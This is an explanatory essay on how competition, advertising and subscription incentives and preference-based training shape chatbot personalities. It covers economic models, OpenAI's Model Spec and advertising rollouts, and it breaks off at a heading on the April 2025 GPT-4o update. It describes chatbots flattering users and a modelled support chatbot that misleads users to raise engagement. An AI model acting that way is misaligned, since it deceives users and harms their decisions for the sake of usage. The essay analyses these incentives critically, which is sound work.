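# Competition between AI companies and the personalities of their chatbots

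## What is a chatbot's personality, and who decides it?

A chatbot is a program that holds conversations in ordinary language. The best-known ones, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. A chatbot's personality, or persona, is the stable manner and dispositions it shows across conversations, such as warmth, bluntness or humour. The companies that make chatbots shape it on purpose, and they compete with one another for users. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) noted growing criticism of chatbots for flattering people. Some people suspect that companies supply the flattery because it wins users.

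Manner and information are separate things, up to a point. Suppose a job applicant pastes in a cover letter and asks whether it is ready to send. The letter runs to two pages where the advert asks for one, it misspells the employer's name, and its second paragraph is good. A chatbot could report all of that in very different ways:

| Manner | Answer |
|---|---|
| Flattering | What a terrific letter! Your second paragraph is superb. It's two pages and the advert wants one, and there's a typo in the company's name, but any employer would be lucky to have you. |
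| Blunt | No. It's two pages and the advert wants one. You misspelled the company's name. The second paragraph is good. |
| Playful | Your second paragraph deserves an interview. Sadly it arrives with two pages of luggage and the advert allows one. The company would also like its name back, with all the letters in order. |
| Neutral | The letter is two pages long and the advert asks for one. The company's name contains a spelling error. The second paragraph is strong. |

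The applicant who gets the flattering answer has the same facts as the others, but is probably the most likely to send the letter unchanged. So a chatbot's manner can matter even when it changes no facts. Its character may also affect more than its wording. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Character Training* that an assistant's character influences its apparent values, beliefs and ethics as well as its surface behaviour.

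Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026), in *Same Voice, Different Lab*, adapted a method from that work to rank a model's personality traits. They offered the model two traits from a list of 144, told it to adopt one without announcing which, and had a second model judge the choice from the answer. After 10,256 rounds per model, they scored each trait from its wins and losses, much as chess players are rated. The method measures which traits a model chooses when offered labels. It is weaker evidence about ordinary use, where nobody mentions labels and a model that always avoided "sycophantic" in the test could still overpraise a cover letter.

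### Sycophancy, warmth and engagement

Sycophancy means agreeing with, praising or validating a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. Flattery is sycophantic praise. The reply that says any employer would be lucky to have the applicant is flattery, because the chatbot has no information about the applicant beyond one flawed letter.

OpenAI (2025) gave a usable test of whether a model is just agreeing with the user in the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. The facts in an answer should stay the same however the user words the question and whatever opinion the user attaches to it. Praise is harder to judge. In one example, a user shows the assistant a haiku about eating fast food in a hotel room. The answer that OpenAI marks as a violation admires the poem without mentioning that it departs from the traditional 5-7-5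 syllable pattern. The approved answer mentions this but also calls the poem's moment "unique and evocative", so a strict reader might call both answers flattering.

Warmth is friendliness and attention to how the user feels, and a warm answer can disagree. In another example from OpenAI, a user wants to stop talking to all their friends because the friends never understand. In the approved reply, the chatbot sympathises, warns that cutting everyone off might feel even lonelier, and asks whether the user has told the friends any of this. In the rejected reply, it agrees that people let you down and suggests relying on the chatbot instead. The rejected reply is warm, sycophantic and good for usage figures, which helps explain why people confuse the three ideas.

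Engagement is how often and how long people use a product. Companies track it with figures such as daily active users (the number of people who open the product on a given day) or the share of users who return. A useful answer can lower engagement, because someone who asks for the capital of France needs only one line and can then leave. The 2025 edition told the assistant to ask questions that serve the user, "not merely to keep the conversation going", and to answer a goodbye with a goodbye. Yet many of the replies that OpenAI approved end in a question. One explains planetary orbits, then asks what else in astronomy the user has been wondering about. A question meant to prolong the conversation can look identical to a helpful follow-up, so a count of closing questions is poor evidence of motive.

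High engagement doesn't prove manipulation, because people also return to tools that work. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" implies that some time on the site is beneficial, and OpenAI has to judge which.

### Where the manner comes from

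Several parties shape a chatbot's manner in turn, but nobody in particular decides the earliest layer. During pre-training, the long first phase of learning from text, a model practises predicting how documents continue. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains that predicting a novel or a forum quarrel requires some grasp of the people in it, so the model learns to imitate a huge cast of characters. Marks and colleagues think the human characters in the training text are the likely reason that finished models sometimes talk as if they were human. Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked why humans crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending-machine business, told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person and was wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. At this stage, a company controls the chatbot's manner mostly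 by choosing the training text.

Post-training then narrows the many possible characters to one. Developers feed the model conversations and adjust its internal numbers so that it produces more of the answers they prefer. Some of those preferences come from records of which answers people liked better, so users' tastes can directly influence the model. Companies also work on the persona itself, which is called character training. Maiya and colleagues describe this as a critical part of industry practice that academics have hardly studied. They published the first open version and report that it shapes a persona more effectively and with more control than giving the model written instructions or directly altering its internal activity.

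Krishna and colleagues compared the trait rankings of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, which they say very probably share the same pre-trained base. "Poetic" fell from 29th place in GPT-4o to 124th in GPT-5.1, while "patient" climbed from 79th to 17th. If the models do share a base, later training accounts for nearly all of that change. Companies also make smaller adjustments between major models. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026) covers one from February 2026, which OpenAI said gave GPT-5.2 Instant a more measured tone. People who used that model got the new tone without having asked for it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the update "not a huge change".

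The staff who do this training need a target, and several companies now publish one. OpenAI has issued versions of its Model Spec since 2024, and Anthropic has a constitution for Claude. In September 2026, Microsoft AI published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a 37-page document meant to guide its models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Such documents do not run inside the chatbot like computer code, and OpenAI calls its own an interface rather than an implementation. OpenAI writes the Model Spec mainly for human readers, usually aims zero to three months ahead of what its models already do, and admits that the models on sale do not fully match it. A rule against sycophancy in the Model Spec is therefore good evidence of what OpenAI intends, but finding out how ChatGPT behaves requires observing ChatGPT itself.

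The guidelines also keep changing. In October 2026 OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version built around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The revision drops most of the style rules, Constantin reports, but still instructs the model not to tell people what it thinks they want to hear. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version close to the old one overall but objects to the loss of the style rules. "Love humanity" and "be curious" had been whole sections, and Mowshowitz denies that loving humanity is a "style" that a company can retire. Mowshowitz also sees a widening gap between the spec and Claude's constitution, which emphasises character and virtue. OpenAI may well go on training for curiosity without a written section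 on it, but outsiders lose some of the public text they could use to check a chatbot's tone.

The company that runs a chatbot can place hidden instructions, called a system prompt, ahead of the user's first message, and a business that builds its own app on the model can add more. OpenAI gives the example of a shop that tells its customer-service bot not to grant refunds, to use empathetic language when it refuses, and to keep the instruction about empathy secret. OpenAI wants the bot to admit that it cannot give refunds and to stay silent about the rest. The customer then has no easy way to find out that the shop requested the sympathy. OpenAI promises never to use system prompts to compromise objectivity on purpose in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but this promise does not cover what other businesses build.

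Users are the last to shape a chatbot's personality. *OpenAI gives users a mixing board for AI personality* (Çıtak, 2025) reports that since December 2025 people have been able to set ChatGPT's warmth, enthusiasm and use of emoji to more, less or default. They can also write standing instructions, and the product can store memories of earlier chats. OpenAI treats both the instructions and the memories as product features outside the model. Users can also change the chatbot's tone unintentionally, because OpenAI lets it follow cues in the conversation. For example, a greeting of "yooooooooo" should get a "Yo!" back.

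In the 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, "Be warm" was a guideline that the mood of a chat could shift, while only an explicit instruction could override "Don't be sycophantic." Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the 2026 edition adds a subsection on how past conversations and memories should inform the model's sense of what people want. A chatbot with a memory can drift toward each user's tastes, so the same product may behave somewhat differently with different people.

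Formally, OpenAI writes the Spec and trains the models, developers direct their own applications within the Spec's limits, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. In practice, OpenAI's defaults probably matter most, because they apply to everyone who never changes the settings.

### The companies and their income

Besides ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the main products in late 2026 include xAI's Grok, Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI. The leading Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and Moonshot, which makes Kimi. Mistral is their best-known French rival. These companies earn money from subscriptions, business use and advertising in different proportions, and each source of income gives them a different reason to care how a chatbot talks. A heavy user costs far more to serve than a light user who pays the same monthly fee, though the light user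 may be quicker to cancel. Businesses buy accounts for their staff, or pay by the token (a fragment of text, often shorter than a word) to run a model inside their own software. Padding adds to the cost when they pay by the token, and OpenAI gave that as one reason for its models to avoid redundant text. Advertising, long the core business of Google and Meta, brings in more money when people stay longer, because there is room to show them more adverts.

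### Three claims about competition

Three claims about what competition does to personality run through the debate:

1. Competition rewards flattery and habit-forming talk. People enjoy hearing that they are right, they come back for more, and a company that refuses to supply it loses them to one that will.
2. Competition makes companies differ. A newcomer gains little by sounding exactly like the market leader, so it tries to be ruder, gentler or more businesslike.
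3. Competition and copying make chatbots alike. Companies chase the same users, train on much the same text and can learn from one another's models.

More than one of these can be true, of different traits. Chatbots could become more alike in how they lay out an answer and less alike in their humour, while all becoming a little too generous in their feedback on things like cover letters. Krishna and colleagues tested nine models from nine companies in early 2026 and found that the models agreed closely on the traits they expressed most, such as systematic, methodical and analytical. They disagreed most on traits in the middle of the rankings, such as poetic and playful. This fits the idea that chatbots work through questions in similar ways but differ in their humour. The study compared the models at only one point in time, so it doesn't show whether they have grown more alike, nor does it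 show whether competition made them similar. All nine models also ranked "sycophantic" among their 15 least preferred traits, but the test named the trait explicitly, so the ranking may not reflect how they behave with users.

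## What does economics predict when chatbots compete for attention?

Before ChatGPT, economists argued about whether competition rewards habit-forming products in social media and video games, many of which are free to use and earn money from adverts or add-ons. Textbook economics predicts that competition protects customers, because a company that serves them badly loses them to another. In *Addictive Platforms*, Ichihashi and Kim (2022) worked out when that prediction fails. The paper, published in Management Science in 2023, is still the clearest explanation of why competition might make a chatbot worse.

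### When rivalry makes a product more addictive

The model has a few platforms and one consumer. Each platform chooses how addictive to make its free service. The consumer sees these choices, then joins as many platforms as they like and divides a limited amount of time among them. A platform earns more when it gets more of that time.

Ichihashi and Kim call a service more addictive if it is worth less to the consumer overall but each additional minute on it is worth more. They motivate this definition with habit. Past use sets the level against which people judge today's use, so a habitual user needs more time than a newcomer to get the same satisfaction. Someone who foresees this would rather not sign up, but once they have, they spend longer on the service than they would on a less addictive one.

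In symbols, a consumer who spends time a on a service with addictiveness d gets u(a, d) from it. Their payoff is the sum of these amounts over all the services they joined, minus a cost C that grows with total time. Total time cannot exceed a cap, A. For their illustrations Ichihashi and Kim use

u(a, d) = 1 − e^(d − a)

and set the cost at half the total time. With this formula the first d units of time only bring the consumer up to zero, and later units add less and less.

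A rival changes a company's calculation in two ways. The consumer now has somewhere else to go, so a company that makes its service too unpleasant may lose them entirely. But there are also minutes to take from the rival, and addictiveness is how to take them. Which effect wins depends on how scarce time is. Call A(0) the time the consumer would freely spend on a single service with no addictiveness at all. Ichihashi and Kim prove that if the cap A is no higher than A(0), two competing platforms choose more addictiveness than a monopolist would, and the consumer is strictly worse off than under monopoly. The monopolist already gets every available minute, so it has no reason to degrade the service. (This assumes that a monopolist with nothing to gain from addictiveness picks the version that is kinder to the consumer. The assumption becomes unnecessary if addictive features cost money to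 build.)

In a worked example, one unit of time is an hour and the user has 36 minutes a day. Under the formula, they would spend about 42 minutes on one mild service if they could, so time is scarce. A lone company sets addictiveness at zero, gets all 36 minutes and leaves the user with a payoff of 0.151.

Now a second company enters. If both stayed at zero, the user would spend 18 minutes on each and get 0.218, which is better than before because the early minutes on any service are the most valuable. But suppose one company raises its addictiveness to 0.05, or three minutes. The user shifts toward it, to 19.5 minutes against 16.5, and still does better using both services than dropping the worse one. The move pays, so the rival copies it. The escalation stops only when the user is on the verge of dropping one of them:

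2 × u(0.3, d) = u(0.6, d)

The cost of time is the same on both sides and cancels. The solution is d ≈ 0.07, about four minutes. Each company still has 18 minutes of the user's day, so neither has gained, and the user's payoff has fallen to 0.112.

The result reverses when the user has 72 minutes available. A lone company can then get the user to spend more time, and it raises addictiveness until joining is barely worthwhile for the user. A competitor limits how far the company can raise addictiveness.

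| Time available per day | Companies | Addictiveness | User's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 minutes | One | 0 minutes | 0.151 |
| 36 minutes | Two | 4 minutes | 0.112 |
| 72 minutes | One | 18 minutes | 0 |
| 72 minutes | Two | 12 minutes | 0.050 |

In this example, the two effects balance at about 49 minutes a day. The exact number depends on the formula, but the reversal is general.

Adding platforms has much the same effect as giving users less time. However much time a user has, if the first moments on a service are valuable enough, then with enough platforms competition is worse for the user than a cartel of the same platforms. Users can't fix this individually, because one person cutting back doesn't change what the companies build. Ichihashi and Kim show that the platforms would also all earn more by agreeing to limit addictive features, if those features are expensive enough to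 build.

### How well do chatbots fit?

Ichihashi and Kim's model applies to flattery only if flattery makes a chatbot less attractive to join, which is true only for people who notice it. They say the model suits consumers who know they are susceptible to addictive features and may stay away as a result. A programmer who is told that every draft is brilliant soon learns that the praise is uninformative, and may go elsewhere. But flattery probably works best on people who take it for honest feedback, and they find a flattering chatbot more attractive both before they join and while they use it.

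Ichihashi and Kim separately consider features that raise both the value of joining a platform and the pull of further use. In their model, competing platforms supply more of such a feature than a cartel would, however much time people have, and consumers gain. The gain depends on consumers being right about what is good for them. If an applicant enjoys a chatbot's praise and loses the job, the model's payoff includes the enjoyment but not the loss. So when users don't notice flattery, the prediction that competition increases it becomes stronger, because nobody refuses to join over it, but the conclusion that users benefit becomes hard to trust.

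The second motivation for the model fits chatbots with memory rather well. A service asks for personal data at sign-up. People dislike handing it over, but the service can then tailor itself to them, which makes each minute of use more rewarding.

The harmful result also depends on people using several services at once, which economists call multihoming. If consumers could join only one platform, companies would compete to be chosen, and addictiveness would fall to zero. Opening a second chatbot takes a minute and often costs nothing, so ordinary users seem to fit the model. An employer that buys one chatbot for its whole staff is closer to the single-platform case.

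Scarcity of attention is harder to judge. People have a limited number of tasks, such as writing cover letters and fixing spreadsheets, and if tasks fix the total amount of use, companies can only compete for shares of it, which is the harmful case. Someone who chats for companionship can keep talking all evening, which is closer to the case where a rival protects users. Taken literally, the model therefore implies that competition is more dangerous among work tools than among companion chatbots. Critics of chatbots fear nearly the reverse. The result seems more likely to reflect a limit of the model, which leaves out loneliness, than to be a reason to worry less about companions.

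The model fits chatbots least well on how companies earn their income. Ichihashi and Kim also solve a version in which platforms charge a fixed price for joining and earn nothing from the time users spend, and every platform then sets addictiveness at zero. Users can still be worse off, because they have to pay. In the 36-minute example, each company would charge 0.067 and the user would keep 0.084, less than the 0.112 they get from two free, mildly addictive services.

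### Should a chatbot sound like its rivals?

Most people would want less addictiveness if they thought about it, but people disagree about how much bluntness or humour they want. Economists usually analyse choices about traits like these with a model from Harold Hotelling's *Stability in Competition* (1929), in which sellers choose where to stand along a line of customers.

In a simple model, chatbots sit on a scale from 0, very gentle, to 10, very blunt. Users are spread evenly along it, and each picks the nearest chatbot. Two companies at 3 and 7 have half the users each. If the one at 3 moves to 6, it wins everybody below 6.5, which is 65% of the market. Its rival then has a reason to move too, and the only arrangement in which neither can gain by moving is both at 5. They still have half the users each, but the average user is now 2.5 points from the nearest chatbot, compared with 1.25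 if the companies were at 2.5 and 7.5.

In 1979 Claude d'Aspremont, Jean Jaskold Gabszewicz and Jacques-François Thisse found a flaw in Hotelling's argument that this clustering would survive when companies also set their own prices. Companies with identical products can compete only on price, so they undercut each other until the profit is gone. Making their products different protects them, because a user who loves bluntness will pay more before switching to a gentle chatbot. If a user's annoyance grows with the square of the distance between the personality they want and the one they get, the two companies end up at opposite ends of the scale.

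The prediction therefore depends heavily on whether chatbots compete on price. Free versions all cost the same, which favours clustering, while paid plans give companies a reason to be distinctive. A company that runs both on the same AI model has to compromise. The prediction also changes when there are more than two companies. With three companies and fixed prices, no arrangement is stable, because at least one company can always gain by moving. With four, they settle in two pairs, a quarter of the way in from each end of the line. Hotelling's model therefore doesn't establish whether competition makes chatbots alike or different, but it suggests that differences are more likely to appear among paid plans.

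Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer applied similar reasoning to beliefs in *The Market for News* (2005). In their model, readers enjoy newspapers that confirm what they already think. If all readers share a belief, competition makes papers cheaper but no less slanted. If readers disagree, two papers divide them up, and each slants further than its own readers' views would justify, because it can charge more when it differs more from its rival. A conscientious person who reads both papers can still become fairly well informed by comparing their slants.

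Unlike a newspaper, which prints the same edition for every reader, a chatbot can be gentle with one person and blunt with the next, through settings, memory or cues in the conversation. In Hotelling's model, each company can then occupy every point on the line at once, so none has to choose a side of the market. A distinctive manner no longer shields a company from price competition, and personality varies more between users of one product than between products. *The Market for News* finds that readers can get a more accurate picture by comparing newspapers with different slants, but this benefit disappears when chatbots adapt to the user. Someone who checks ChatGPT's answer with Claude may find that both lean toward what the person already believed, and the agreement will look like confirmation.

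That is a deduction, and at least one experiment complicates it. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that talking to a sycophantic chatbot made participants' behaviour less polarised on average. The study measured sycophancy mainly by counting how many considerations in an answer supported the participant's initial leaning and how many opposed it. A chatbot that mostly agrees with someone can still mention an objection they hadn't thought of and may not have come across on their own.

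A chatbot also has to know something about a person to adapt to them, so a company still has to choose one default manner for strangers. Hotelling's reasoning should apply best to that default, which is what most reviewers and first-time users compare.

### Models of rival AI companies

Among studies that model AI providers directly, the most optimistic result comes from *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025). In its model, a user called Alice has to choose an action without knowing the state of the world. Several AI systems have information that would help her, but each has its own goals. Each company commits in advance to a conversation rule, which fixes how its system will continue any possible conversation, much as a company does when it releases a finished model. Alice knows the rules, talks to the systems and then acts.

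No company needs to share Alice's goals. Some weighted mix of the companies' goals must come close to hers, however. Writing U_i for the goal of company i and u_A for Alice's, there must be weights w_i, none of them negative, and a constant c such that for every action a and state y

| Σ w_i U_i(a, y) + c − u_A(a, y) | ≤ ε

where ε is a small error. Collina and colleagues explain this with a doctor who consults AI systems from several drug companies. Each system wants the patient to recover but also favours its sponsor's drug. Suppose there are three drugs, and each company values a prescription of its own drug at 3 extra points. In the average of the three goals every drug carries the same bonus of 1 point, so the average ranks the drugs exactly as the doctor would.

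Under this condition, Collina and colleagues prove that if a perfectly aligned system could have led Alice to her best action, she also finds that action in every equilibrium of the game between the misaligned systems. In another version, she tests all the systems and then uses only the one that serves her best. She again does about as well as she would with a perfectly aligned system, and this proof needs no assumptions about who knows what.

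The drug companies' biases cancel because they point in different directions. But if every AI company earns more when users feel flattered and stay longer, they are all biased towards flattery, and no mix with positive weights can remove that bias. One company without that motive would be enough to satisfy the condition, since all the weight could go on it. That is a decent argument for having companies that earn their money in different ways. But Alice also has to recognise the better system, and she cares only about making the right decision, so the model does not describe people who choose a chatbot partly because it is nice to them.

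Collina and colleagues tested whether such mixes exist. In one experiment, they wrote a prompt to stand in for a human judge, had a language model reword it 100 times to produce imperfect copies, and used each copy to assess 1,000 ethical scenarios. The best mix of copies matched the original judge substantially better than any single copy did. They found the same with film ratings and with real people's answers to opinion polls. The rewordings probably err in many directions, so averaging cancels some of their errors, whereas a shared commercial motive biases chatbots in the same direction. The polling test is more realistic, but it concerns opinions rather than attempts to keep users talking.

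The evaluator's goal matters just as much in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026), where AI systems compete for an evaluator's approval. One system has access to the relevant source or data, the other does not, and the evaluator tries to pick the better-informed answer. In the basic version, the informed system answers truthfully, and any invented answers come from the uninformed one, which is trying to get selected. Extensions of the model produce exceptions. The main application is post-training, where developers use comparisons between answers to decide what to reward. The basic version does not cover evaluators who reward the more pleasant answer, and many real users may be evaluators of that kind.

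A company rewarded for engagement has a motive to mislead people even without a rival. *Sweet Little Lies* (2026) models an emotional support chatbot that gains whenever the user engages. Talking helps the user in some situations and wastes their time in others, and the chatbot sends a signal about which one they are in. Suppose talking helps 30% of the time, and the user engages only when they think the chance of it helping is at least 50%. Without a signal, they never engage. The chatbot's best strategy is to recommend talking whenever it would help and also in about 43% of the cases where it wouldn't. The user then has a 50% chance of benefiting whenever they hear the recommendation, so they follow it, and engagement rises from 0 to 60%.

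In this example, the user's average payoff is 0.35 with or without the chatbot, which occasionally lies, but an honest chatbot would raise it to 0.5. A competitor could therefore win the user over by being honest, if the user could tell which of the two was lying. The more hopeful result of Collina and colleagues depends on the same condition, and flattery makes it harder to meet.

### What another message is worth

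Whether a company wants longer conversations depends partly on who pays for them. In this example, a user sends 600 messages a month but would send 660 if the chatbot were more ingratiating, and each answer costs the company 0.2 cents to produce. The company could show an advert with every fifth answer, offer an ad-free plan at a flat $20 a month, or charge one cent per message. The example prices a thousand ad views at $25, because Stan (2026), in *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses*, reported that ChatGPT's price had dropped to that level from $60 within weeks.

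| How the company earns | Extra income from 60 messages | Extra cost | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | $0.30 | $0.12 | +$0.18 |
| Flat subscription | $0.00 | $0.12 | −$0.12 |
| Pay-per-use | $0.60 | $0.12 | +$0.48 |

All the numbers except the advertising price are invented, but the direction of the effects is still informative. At an advertising price of $25, an average message brings in half a cent, so longer conversations pay only if an answer costs less than that. At the earlier price of $60, the threshold was 1.2 cents. The fall in advertising prices weakened the motive to prolong conversations, at least per message.

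The flat subscription, under which every extra message is a loss, is safest only if the chatbot's manner doesn't affect renewals. Suppose 95% of subscribers renew each month, so the average subscriber stays for 20 months. At $20 a month less $1.20 in running costs, that subscriber is worth $376. If the ingratiating manner raises renewal to 96%, the average stay becomes 25 months and the subscriber is worth $467, even after the cost of the extra messages. A rise from 95% to 95.03% would be enough to break even. A flat fee therefore removes the reward for time but leaves a large reward for whatever makes people reluctant to cancel, which might be good answers or might be flattery. Ichihashi and Kim's version with prices doesn't include this effect because their consumer joins once and never has to renew.

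Pay-per-use has the largest direct reward for volume in the table, but customers see the bill, so a business that pays for each answer will notice padding and can move to a cheaper supplier. The business may also want long conversations for its own reasons. If it runs a companion app on another company's model, the relevant incentive comes from the app's business model, not the model maker's.

Advertising income doesn't simply rise with time spent chatting either. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says the company matches adverts to the topic of the conversation, past chats and earlier reactions to adverts. During its test, it kept adverts away from sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics. Ten minutes comparing tents may therefore earn the company more than three hours about a break-up. As long as rules like these hold, conversations like the one about the break-up,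 where flattery and dependence would do the most harm, are also among the least profitable to prolong, though they may still bring the person back later for conversations that carry adverts.

*Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) models a company that earns money from both advertising and subscriptions. Adverts reduce how useful people find an answer, but a better answer makes the advert beside it more valuable, for instance because a more capable model can better identify what a shopper needs. Advertising can then fund useful service for people who would otherwise get none. Others lose, including premium subscribers who never see an advert. The company makes its middle plans worse than it would without advertising, which gives premium subscribers less reason to downgrade and lets the company charge them more for the same service. Limiting advertising can be better for consumers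 than either banning it or leaving it unrestricted.

Ji and colleagues study a monopoly, and a rival with a good, cheap plan could undo the price rise. Their model doesn't include personality. It does give a reason why an advertising company might want a chatbot to be good at its job, which is missing from the simple account based on time on screen.

### Advertising so far

According to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*, OpenAI postponed its planned adverts in its "code red" of December 2, 2025 so that staff could concentrate on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI announced the adverts on January 16, 2026, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*. It promised that they would not influence answers and that advertisers would not see conversations. The promise most relevant to personality was "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

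The test began in the United States on February 9, for adults on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. More expensive plans had no adverts. People on the free plan could also turn adverts off in exchange for fewer free messages a day. This limit suggests that OpenAI regards a free message without an advert as a cost, rather than simply wanting more messages.

The business then grew quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that by the end of August it was bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users at the time, so that is less than a dollar per weekly user per year, or about three advert views a month at $25 per thousand. Users who could see adverts brought in more than this average, since many people were on plans or in countries without them. Still, the average is far below both the 120 views a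 month in the calculation above and the $96 a year that a Go subscriber pays. By October, adverts were in 89 countries and had attracted more than 100,000 advertisers since launch, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Earlier that month, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) had introduced picture adverts and gave an example that appears while the user waits for ChatGPT to generate an image.

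Anthropic instead used the absence of adverts as a selling point. It pledged to keep Claude free of them in *Claude is a space to think*, and Axios' *Anthropic pledges ad-free Claude, with a Super Bowl shot at ChatGPT* (2026) described the television advert that accompanied the pledge in February. Anthropic's argument bears directly on personality. It wrote that even adverts kept separate from the answers would give a company a reason to maximise how long people stay and how often they return, when the most useful conversation might be a short one. Anthropic earns its money from business contracts and subscriptions, so the pledge cost it less than it would have cost OpenAI. It also left open the possibility of changing its mind, and promised to explain its reasons if it did. In November 2026 it was still ruling adverts out, though Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad*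 suggested that its stock market listing and heavy financial commitments could test this.

Google had said repeatedly that it had no plans for adverts in the Gemini app, but a job listing in December 2026 suggested otherwise, as Schwartz (2026) noted in *Google Ads Are Coming To Gemini*. Dosi (2026) reported in *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* that the listing came from Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, and concerned adverts based on users' conversations. The listing is evidence that Google plans such adverts, but not that it has a product. Google already places adverts in AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search engine, and Ji and colleagues note that it chooses these adverts using both the query and the text of the generated answer.

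Meta uses what people say to its AI features to personalise adverts across its other apps, according to Ji and colleagues. It can therefore earn money from a chat that contains no adverts, by using it to choose which ones to show the person later on Instagram. This gives Meta a reason to want people to confide in its chatbot as well as spend time with it, and a warm chatbot may be good at getting people to open up. Elon Musk told advertisers in August 2025 that they would be able to pay to appear among the suggestions made by xAI's chatbot, Grok, the Financial Times reported.

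None of this shows that advertising has changed how a chatbot talks. The closest evidence on ChatGPT is OpenAI's own update from March 2026, which reported that adverts had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them. Those figures describe how users reacted to the adverts, and they would look the same, or might even improve, if ChatGPT had become slightly more flattering in the meantime. Ji and colleagues cite an experiment by Qin and others that also concerns how people see the chatbot rather than how it behaves, but that did find an effect on trust. Labelling a product as advertising, when users had explicitly asked for it, made them see the AI as less neutral and trust it less.

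EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how OpenAI uses one system to read the conversation and nominate matching adverts, and another to write the reply. This separation makes it harder for an advertiser to influence a particular answer, but it doesn't address Anthropic's worry that the people who set goals for the next model will start to care more about usage once revenue depends on it. That worry is a competitor's prediction, based on the history of other advertising-funded products.

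The timing is also evidence against blaming adverts alone. ChatGPT's best-known episode of flattery came in April 2025, more than nine months before it carried any adverts. A company might build a large audience first and sell advertising later, but subscriptions and competition for users could have produced the same behaviour. Comparing answers on the free and paid plans would reveal an effect of advertising only if OpenAI gave the people who see adverts a more flattering chatbot. If advertising changed the training of a model that both groups use, paying customers would get the same flattery.

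## How do users' reactions get into a model's tone?

A company can train a chatbot to flatter people without intending to. If it records which answers people like and trains the next version to produce more of them, that version may flatter people because they like that too. The same records help the company get rid of mistakes and rambling, so even a company that doesn't want flattery has good reasons to use them.

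### From a click to a changed manner

Suppose the applicant with the flawed cover letter gives the flattering answer a thumbs-up. Later, ChatGPT shows two answers side by side and asks which is better, and the applicant picks the kinder one. Researchers call records of these reactions preference data. One click makes no noticeable difference, but a company can pool millions of them to train a separate program, the reward model, to predict which answers people will like. The reward model can then rate any number of new answers without anyone reading them.

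OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the remaining steps. Developers first train a model on ideal answers written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, several reward signals rate the answer, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. One signal measures whether users like the answer. Others measure whether it is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec. OpenAI decides how much weight each signal gets.

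This work produces candidate versions of the chatbot. OpenAI runs automated tests on them and has experienced staff chat with them in what it calls a "vibe check". It then tries a promising candidate on a small share of users in an A/B test, which compares how randomly chosen groups behave when given different versions. The company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between side-by-side responses, and patterns of use before deciding whether to release the candidate to everyone.

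Companies therefore use users' reactions both to train a candidate model and to judge it. If users like being praised, the A/B test is a poor safeguard against flattery, because the same preference that made the candidate flattering in training will help it do well in the test.

### How a small preference grows

Reward models usually rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score, r, and the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

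P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training a reward model means finding the scores that best fit the choices people made.

Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers from two models, found that answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Some of the positive answers may have won because they were also better, but suppose tone was the only reason. Then 16 people prefer the positive answer for every 9 who prefer the neutral one, and the gap in scores is the natural logarithm of 16/9, or about 0.575.

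Now take a model that gushes in 10% of its answers before reinforcement learning. Developers commonly add a penalty for departing from the original model, so that training doesn't chase the score at any cost. If the penalty has strength β, the best achievable balance between score and penalty is

odds of gushing after training = odds before × e^(0.575 / β)

| Penalty for departing from the original model | Share of answers that gush |
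|---|---|
| Before training | 10% |
| Strong (β = 1) | 16% |
| Weak (β = 0.2) | 66% |
| Very weak (β = 0.1) | 97% |
| None | 100% |

More than a third of people preferred the neutral answer, but under a very weak penalty almost nobody gets one. This happens even though the reward model captured people's preferences exactly, because training favoured whichever answer scored higher, however small the difference.

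Other reward signals can limit this. Suppose one of them, perhaps based on the Model Spec, takes 0.5 off the score of a gushing answer. With β at 0.1, the model then gushes 19% of the time instead of 97%. If the developers halve that signal's weight, the share rises to 74%, even though users' tastes haven't changed. Companies seldom publish their settings, so outsiders can't do this calculation for a real product, but they do know of one occasion when the balance between signals went wrong.

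### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

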